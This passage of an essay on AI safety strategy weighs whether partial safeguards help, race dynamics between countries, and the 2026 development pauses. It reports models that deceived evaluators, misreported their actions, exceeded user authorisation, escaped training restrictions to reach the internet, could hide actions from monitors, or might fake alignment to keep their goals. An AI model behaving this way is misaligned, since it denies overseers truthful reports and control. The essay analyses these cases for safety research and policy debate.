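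He was most concerned about long tasks. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business for years and rewards it for making money. Gathering resources and influence would help it succeed, so training could reinforce that behavior. If the model developed long-term goals of its own, it might behave well during training to stop developers from changing them. Training based only on results could not then correct those goals.

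Good behaviour in current models is therefore weaker evidence for optimism than it seems. Suppose someone sees a 50 per cent chance that these harder problems will prove manageable. If current models would behave well 90 per cent of the time in that case and 70 per cent of the time otherwise, seeing them behave well should raise her estimate only to 56 per cent. Similarly, an auditor who has caught every fraud in a village shop has not shown that she could catch one at an international bank, where the people hiding it may understand the accounts better than she does.

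Hubinger wants researchers to use model organisms, the deliberately misaligned models described earlier, to study what training on long tasks might do. He also wants better ways to look inside models. He argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but that it is not clear it will get better at doing so without thinking about the test. This is promising because it suggests a check that does not automatically get harder as models improve.

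He supports automating alignment research but does not want to leave the hard parts to an automated researcher. People would first need to align that researcher, which might require solving some of those hard parts. They would also need to understand the problems well enough to judge its work. If companies were racing one another, the automated researcher might not have enough time.

Since he wrote, AI agents have come closer to the long tasks that worried him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked over several days and cooperated to get around restrictions, though this is still far from running a company for years.

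### A model that became less reliable

Leike's audits showed models becoming better aligned through 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

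The model had become more useful in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. These goals conflict when the obstacle is a restriction that the model has no permission to bypass.

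This was not the model that got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear. Mint also reports that in simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks. So more than one recent OpenAI model has shown signs of trouble, though the tests measured different things.

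The OpenAI case shows that a newer model can be more capable but less well aligned than the one before. In the chain of handovers that Leike and Garriga-Alonso describe, this would have been a failed step. However, one company's models cannot establish a trend for the whole industry, and it is reassuring that OpenAI's tests found the problem and that the company acted on it.

OpenAI plans to find the cause of the model's deceptive behaviour and reuse the same base model, with training that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. This may work, or it may teach the model to give more convincing reports without making them more honest, so OpenAI will need tests that distinguish these outcomes. The company does not think the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing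 at full speed for much longer.

Other tests have missed serious problems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect one Anthropic model's strong inclination to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The two reports may concern the same work. Either way, they weaken the assumption that good audit results mean a model is safe, and automated alignment research depends heavily on such audits to measure progress.

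### How much AI speeds up AI research

Developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, collected many of these figures in November 2026.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | More than 90 per cent |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August |
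| AI agents' work at OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 workdays for each human workday |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, as METR estimates it | About twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 |

Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Suppose programming takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time. If AI did all of it instantly, she would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before. The 26 per cent figure is also partly a matter of judgement, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

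METR's estimate comes closest to measuring speed, but it covers only tasks with a clear goal. METR thinks AI is probably contributing to the faster progress, but does not attribute all of it to AI. Anthropic has said it may soon reach the point its safety policy describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

If capability research as a whole went twice as fast, superintelligence would take 5 years in the illustration, and alignment research would have to go 6 times as fast to finish by then. Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment. The Anthropic experiment suggests that AI could speed up work on faults that people can already measure by well over six times, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made little progress on open-ended questions. If measurable faults made up half of alignment research and AI dealt with them instantly, the other half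 would still take 15 years.

Developers could speed up research by giving people less to do. Anthropic reports that about 80 per cent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person, so removing the waits could make the sessions up to five times as fast. But some of that time is spent waiting for people to decide what to do next or check Claude's work. If alignment research needs their judgement, removing them would make the research faster but less trustworthy.

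People already check very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about 0.0001 per cent of the agents' activity. People still set the main research directions and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect AI systems to be able to develop their successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could then sabotage the tests meant to find faults in its successor.

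## Whether partial safeguards make the eventual failure worse

Partial safeguards may work well enough that developers keep building AI systems. When the safeguards fail, the system they were meant to control may be more powerful than any that people would have built without them. Some philosophers therefore argue that partial safeguards can do more harm than good.

### The climber and the chalk

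Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. If she fell now, she might break a few bones. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would help her climb to a height from which a fall could kill her. Giving her the chalk would therefore be wrong, even though it is a safety device.

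They think people who work on AI safety may be handing out chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. With safeguards, people should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

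If all four claims are true, people should not provide the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

Most safety measures do not fit the argument's premises. Sterilising a scalpel does not make later scalpels more dangerous, and locking a door does not make burglars more skilled. Aviation fits better, because maintenance checklists may have helped airlines to fly larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the benefits of air travel outweigh this risk, but they would worry more if one aircraft could carry millions.

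### How good the safeguards would have to be

Suppose the first failure costs 10 units of harm without safeguards and 100 with them, because it comes later. If failure is certain either way, the safeguards add 90 units of harm. Now suppose they give a chance q that no failure ever occurs. The expected harm with safeguards is then

(1 − q) × 100

which is below 10 only when q is above 0.9. Safeguards with an 80 per cent chance of preventing failure forever would still be worse than none, since the expected harm would be 20.

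More generally, if the first failure costs A without safeguards and B with them, safeguards are worthwhile when q is above 1 − A/B.

| Harm without safeguards | Harm with safeguards | What q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 30, because the safeguards also limit the damage | 0.67 |
| 80 | 100, because harm cannot go any higher | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last two rows describe a climber who is already high enough for a fall to kill her. Chalk can hardly make her fall any worse, so even a small chance that it saves her is worth having. Cappelen and colleagues agree that if harm has a maximum, their argument applies only below the height at which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that the harm from AI has a maximum, because a system could do worse than kill everyone, for instance by torturing people forever. But the disaster that most people in this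 debate fear is extinction, and that harm does have a maximum because it can happen only once.

The threshold therefore depends on how capability grows. If AI jumps to superintelligence before any smaller disaster happens, the first failure is about equally bad with or without safeguards, and any chance of preventing it helps. If AI improves in small steps, safeguards may postpone milder failures that would have happened along the way. The argument against safeguards is most plausible when growth is gradual, although Leike and other optimists count gradual growth in favour of their plan.

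### Whether safety can stay ahead of danger

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. A modest improvement in safety would not answer the argument, because if disasters only became rarer, the next one would come later and involve a more powerful system.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, partly because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Somebody has to write the monitoring code, enforce the rules or press the off switch. They think these people and devices can realistically become only so reliable. That is probably true of each one, but independent checks can catch what the others miss unless the same cause makes them all fail.

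They also argue that safety requires precision while destruction does not. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye is harder still. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not measure how quickly AI safety gets harder. Engineers made flying far safer over decades, even as airliners grew larger and faster.

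AI might help close the gap by doing safety work itself. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same abilities could also cause harm, and that the balance between help and harm would fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both getting stronger over time. Even if Superman is nearly always ahead, one lapse is enough for disaster, and a later lapse would be worse because Luthor would be stronger by then.

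Fluctuations matter less when the safety margin is large. A river will soon overflow a wall built just above its usual level, but a wall well above the highest recorded flood may hold for centuries. Developers could also stop making systems more powerful whenever safety fell behind, if their rivals did the same.

These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will hold forever, though they do not make failure certain. They also make a q above 0.9 look demanding. Even if the chance of failure were only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of no failure would fall below 0.9 after about 105 years.

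The danger might also end once AI reaches a certain level of capability. The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and what researchers learn about safety lowers the danger at every later level of capability. In a model like this, safety work can make a catastrophe less likely overall, instead of only postponing it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a case in which slower development leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The lower figure would not reassure someone who thinks the danger continues after AI has surpassed human scientists.

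Cappelen and Hawthorne returned to these doubts with another philosopher, Simon Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) considers how people could survive for thousands of years alongside extremely powerful AI. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that they have not shown that such systems would come into destructive conflict with people. Svarc points out that countries also have conflicting goals, yet most do not destroy one another. In their published answer, the three philosophers say that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a much more powerful AI. They add that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail. That position is sensible, but it is weaker than the climber argument's starting assumption that failure is certain.

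### Limiting the damage

Another reply is to accept that the safeguards will eventually fail and to add measures that limit the harm when they do. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these measures depend on the same fallible people, and that harm is hard to undo. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a rock into a pond, but cancelling them would take extraordinary precision.

The pond is a poor comparison for safeguards that are in place beforehand. A ship's watertight compartments limit flooding even if nobody stops the leak. Developers can similarly limit the damage an AI agent can do by giving each agent access to only a small part of a company's network.

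A subtler objection is that measures to limit damage might spread out the dates of failures. Suppose the harm from a failure equals the square of the number of years before it occurs. A failure in year 5 causes 25 units of harm. If the measures make year 1 and year 9 equally likely instead, the average date stays at year 5, but the expected harm rises to (1 + 81)/2 = 41. The arithmetic is right, but Cappelen and colleagues give no evidence that such measures would spread the dates out rather than bring them closer together.

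Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because handles help a climber go higher but also give her something to grab as she falls. Chalk only helps her go higher. Many safeguards on current AI are more like handles than chalk. A limit on how much money an agent can spend, for example, makes fraud harder and also caps the loss. But a superintelligence might find a way round the limit, which would then have worked only like chalk, making fraud harder without capping the loss.

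### What people do after the first failure

The calculation so far counts only the first failure, so it implicitly assumes that everyone stops climbing afterwards. Suppose instead that after a failure costing 10, people stop building more powerful systems with probability s. Otherwise they carry on and suffer a failure costing 100 as well. Without safeguards, the expected harm is

10 + (1 − s) × 100

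and safeguards are worthwhile when q is above s − 0.1.

| Chance that people stop after a small disaster | What q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

If a small disaster would probably not stop development, even mediocre safeguards are better than none. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which nothing would stop the later disasters. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so it is obviously right. They add that AI may be different, because an early disaster like the loss of the village might lead people to protect themselves from later ones, and because nobody can be sure that the final catastrophe will come.

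*AI Survival Stories* describes how a safeguard could remove such a warning. In its "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody dies, so AI development continues. Developers later build a system that gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research that led to the second system.

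Accidents have held back some technologies but not others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident made it harder to build reactors although it injured nobody. But car crashes kill more than a million people a year, and cars have continued to get bigger. An AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no simple repair would have prevented it. The Hugging Face break-in did not stop OpenAI from building more capable models for long, but it was a much smaller event than the loss of a city, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster on that scale.

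Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want people to be ready to use any accident to win support for a ban, but their replies to critics stress that this does not mean causing or allowing accidents. They also think a near miss might be enough to win that support. If so, a safeguard can prevent a disaster without hiding the danger, provided that the developer tells the public what nearly happened.

Early failures can also teach engineers something. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if giving the climber chalk is wrong on one climb, it is wrong on every climb. This does not answer the point, because what she learns from one fall may change the next climb. But it is doubtful that the value of learning from failures favours safeguards. Bigger failures may teach more, but only if people survive them, and engineers learned a good deal from the Hugging Face break-in without anyone dying.

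A last reply is that the good powerful AI does before it fails might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

### Safeguards that come with a stopping point

The third premise is true of some safety measures and false of others. One commenter on a forum post of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract objected that they had overlooked pausing, which many of the people most worried about AI want. Pausing is like persuading the climber to stay below six feet, which makes her safer without helping her to climb.

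A developer can also combine safeguards with a rule about when to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a "safety range", the range of capabilities in which existing safety methods work. Evaluators track this range and the capabilities of the best systems, and developers hold back when a system is about to leave it. If developers carry on anyway, the evaluations lose much of their value.

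A rule that let AI become more powerful only while the safeguards still held would be weak because evaluators might put the limit in the wrong place. Several of the techniques that Dung and Mai examined could fail once AI became capable enough, and a developer who had seen them work for a long time before then could easily conclude that it was safe to go a little further.

### Whether reassurance speeds up development

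Safety work might also encourage people to build superintelligence. Hunt argues in Scientific American that any safety solution will have holes and that a superintelligence will find them. He concludes that efforts to make AI safer, including research, industry standards and government orders, enable irresponsible development "under the view that someone, somewhere, will have the solutions in time".

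Partial safeguards could encourage companies to build more powerful AI by making their models more profitable. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that advances in safety "almost always" bring more powerful AI sooner, because companies can sell a model that does what customers want and use it to write their own software. For example, alignment researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn a system that predicted text into ChatGPT. The post adds that faster development is not always more dangerous, since a long delay might let people build up a huge stock of computing power that a new system could suddenly use.

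Wei Dai makes a narrower version of this argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and governments can understand some problems, which Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to allow a system's release until these are solved. Other problems are so obscure that leaders may release the system anyway. Solving the legible problems could therefore do harm by removing leaders' reason to delay release while the obscure problems remain. For instance, executives would worry about a chatbot that threatens customers, but they could more easily ignore one that might change its goals when it became much more capable. The argument assumes that leaders would wait until the problems they understood were solved. Competition might lead them to release the system regardless, in which case it would be better to have solved those problems.

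Safety work could also make things worse by slowing down careful companies, which is almost the opposite of Hunt's worry. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that when safety measures are voluntary, careful companies adopt them and fall behind while reckless ones take the lead. Its example of caution hurting a company is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Department of Defense. The post recommends more work on policy, so that the same rules bind everyone.

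OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra provides some evidence for both effects. Safety work held the company back, since tests led to the cancellation, but if its plan to retrain the model works, it will have a more useful product to sell. Tests and reviews that can block a release are therefore more likely to slow development than training methods that make a model more obedient. This is one decision by one company, and nobody can observe what it would have released without safety research.

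Competition may do more than reassurance to make developers hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. Real companies have much more at stake than the participants did, and more people to answer to. But if companies hurry mainly because they fear losing, abandoning safety research would not slow them down much. Another commenter under the climber paper similarly said that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising ways to align their systems.

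### One per cent or two

Yampolskiy and Hunt agree that no perfect solution is possible, but Yampolskiy thinks an imperfect one may be better than nothing. He told Hunt that searching for solutions might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent. Hunt thought a rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, Yampolskiy is right that the improvement from partial safeguards is worth having. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On Hunt's figures, the improvement would save less than a hundredth of one life on average.

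Yampolskiy's answer is less secure if safety work also makes people more willing to build a superintelligence. Suppose that without safety work there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds one, and a 1 per cent chance of controlling it if they do. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5 per cent. If safety work doubles the chance of control to 2 per cent but raises the chance of building above about 50.5 per cent, disaster becomes more likely.

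If safety work were more effective and raised the chance of control from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance that developers build superintelligence could rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent without making disaster more likely. So people who are nearly certain that control will fail have the most reason to worry about encouraging developers. On Yampolskiy's own figures, safety research is worth doing only if it encourages hardly anyone to build.

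## Whether development can be stopped or slowed

Many people believe that somebody is certain to build a superintelligence, because if one company or country stops, a rival will carry on and overtake it. They conclude that safety research cannot make superintelligence any more likely, that the only useful work is technical, and that careful developers may as well stay in front and try to make the system safe. This argument is the main support for the only-route assumption.

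The argument that superintelligence is inevitable treats preventing it and delaying it as the same thing. Someone could be sure that people will eventually build it and still much prefer that they do so 20 years later.

### The race as a game

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain overwhelming power over the others. On this view, AI would speed up AI research, so even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

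Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. They score the result from 0, where everyone dies, to 10, where a country has the only superintelligence and controls it. If neither builds, each gets 7. A country that lives under its rival's superintelligence gets 2. If both build, each has an even chance of scoring 10 or 2, which averages 6. The first number in each cell is A's score.

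| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
| A builds | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. It gets 10 instead of 7 if B holds back, and 6 instead of 2 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and get 6, although both would have got 7 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table assumes that whoever builds the superintelligence will control it. Amadori and colleagues say this belief is central to the dominance doctrine and distinguishes it from the view that people will lose control and probably die out. Suppose instead that both countries see only a 20 per cent chance of control, and that an uncontrolled system kills everyone.

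| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 0.4, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0.4 | 1.2, 1.2 |

If B holds back, A should now hold back too, since 7 is more than 2. But if B builds, A still does slightly better by building, since 1.2 is more than 0.4. This helps explain why some people who fear superintelligence work on it anyway. They expect somebody else to build it and would rather build it themselves.

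The dilemma has become a problem of trust. On these scores, if c is the chance of control, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above

4c/(7 − 6c)

| Chance of control | Trust in the rival that a country needs before it holds back |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 70 per cent or more | No amount is enough |

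So building is a country's best choice whatever its rival does only if the country is fairly confident of control. How confident it must be depends on the scores it gives the outcomes. If it thinks life without superintelligence is worth 4 instead of 7, and its rival holds back, it would build if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance of control.

Joining a race can also make everyone less careful. If the chance of control is 20 per cent when one country builds alone but 5 per cent when two race, joining is worth 0.3 and staying out is worth 0.4. A pessimist who joins because "someone will build it anyway" must therefore believe that joining does not make the race much more dangerous.

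Countries can also race against a rival that has dropped out. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early work on the American one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise about safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. An answer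 would show how much of Amodei's case depends on the race and how much on his confidence in control.

### What a halt would need

A country will hold back only if it has reason to think its rival is doing the same. Each side would need a limit that both understand and a way to check that the other is keeping to it.

An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 of them would reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. They would use perhaps 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 American homes. A run 1,000 times as large would need a million chips to finish in the same time, and about 1,400 megawatts, which is more than most nuclear reactors produce.

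Inspectors could find the larger run from satellite pictures and electricity records. They could easily miss the smaller one, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building, so they would need to track the chips. The most advanced chips are relatively easy to track because very few companies can make them, and those companies all depend on machines from one Dutch manufacturer. Governments already restrict where such chips go. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But restricting a rival's access to chips does not commit a country to letting inspectors count its own.

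Inspectors would also have to find out what people are using the chips for. Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The best known of these, from 1987, let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites and watch nearly 2,700 missiles being destroyed. Forbidden training runs would be harder to count than missiles because they look much like permitted computing from outside.

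Outsiders working inside the companies could see more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October.

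Such access can reveal real problems. METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Mowshowitz says companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments would guard military secrets at least as closely.

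Verification does not have to be perfect, though. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project that takes five years, they will find it about 83 per cent of the time. That could be enough to produce the trust that the second game requires.

Better training methods are a harder problem. If they keep cutting the computing required to a third each year, a dangerous system that would take 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after about 6.3 years, and a developer could then build it without breaking the treaty's limit. Governments could lower the limit by the same factor each year, but after five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹, a level the treaty would now leave unmonitored. The treaty's restrictions on research into better methods would be much harder to police than its limits on chips. A halt would probably slow such research somewhat, since companies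 could no longer run large experiments, but a limit on computing is still better suited to delaying development by several years than to stopping it for good.

### Bombs, germs and clones

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful restraint. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium without anyone noticing. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI development.

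The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bombs and limited their spread, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had built one. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Companies also earn a great deal from AI, unlike atomic bombs, which nobody sells to the public, and the chips that could be used to develop superintelligence also run useful services.

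Biological weapons are a closer precedent in one respect, because countries gave up a whole class of weapon. The United States ended its programme in 1969, the decision that gave Bill Joy hope, and most countries have since joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. Countries that had nuclear weapons also lost fairly little by giving up biological ones. Giving up a superintelligence that people expected to control would be a much bigger sacrifice.

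Human cloning shows that restraint can work without a worldwide treaty. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Many countries prohibit it, and most scientists disapprove of it. Scientists still use related techniques in medical research, much as supporters of a ban on superintelligence would keep narrow AI. However, few people would gain much from a cloned baby, and no country would fall behind without one. A single scientist can also break such a norm, as He Jiankui did in 2018 when he announced the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but punishing the developers of a superintelligence would not undo it.

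These cases show that countries can forgo or limit a dangerous technology when they see little advantage in it or can monitor one another. None involved a technology with the military and commercial value that people expect of superintelligence. The cases would be a better guide to superintelligence if leaders came to see an uncontrolled one as a danger to themselves, because they would then expect much less value from it.

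### The companies' pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the incentives of a race, in which a developer loses more by pausing when a rival is close behind.

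In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that Amodei later used.

The pauses came after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

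OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a model gained limited access to the internet during training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before restarting. A short pause can therefore do some good, at least when developers know what they need to repair.

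Amodei called in September for a general slowdown, though he did not want to halt training. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He favours a system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Governments might have to exempt companies from competition law to let them agree on such limits.

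The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

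By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and put general releases of new frontier models on hold. The delay did not follow an incident, and Anthropic may extend it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google kept going, with four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

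Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is six generations of models away. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied to each generation, would then add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, and less in practice, because developers could keep using older models. Anthropic describes its 14 days as a first small step, but a company that believes its rivals are a few months behind has little room for larger ones.

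### What governments have agreed

President Trump rejected the call to slow down. He said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times newspaper called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Its suspicion was understandable, because Amodei wanted to keep chip export restrictions while asking China to cooperate.

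On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These deadlines make the accord more specific, but they do not limit how capable a system may become.

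A law could stop or slow development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Punto Informatico thinks AI legislation is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

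Talks between the United States and China have progressed slowly. The two presidents agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to use it, both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

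The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump said he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the clearest result, an agreement that a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

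Companies have paused on their own for days or weeks. Most of these pauses followed incidents, and their main purpose was to repair safeguards so that development could continue. The two leading countries do talk to each other, but no government is known to have adopted a binding limit on superintelligence.

### Unlikely is different from impossible

Critics of the technical route ask whether a solution exists and whether researchers can find it in time. Supporters of a halt should answer the same questions about their own proposal.

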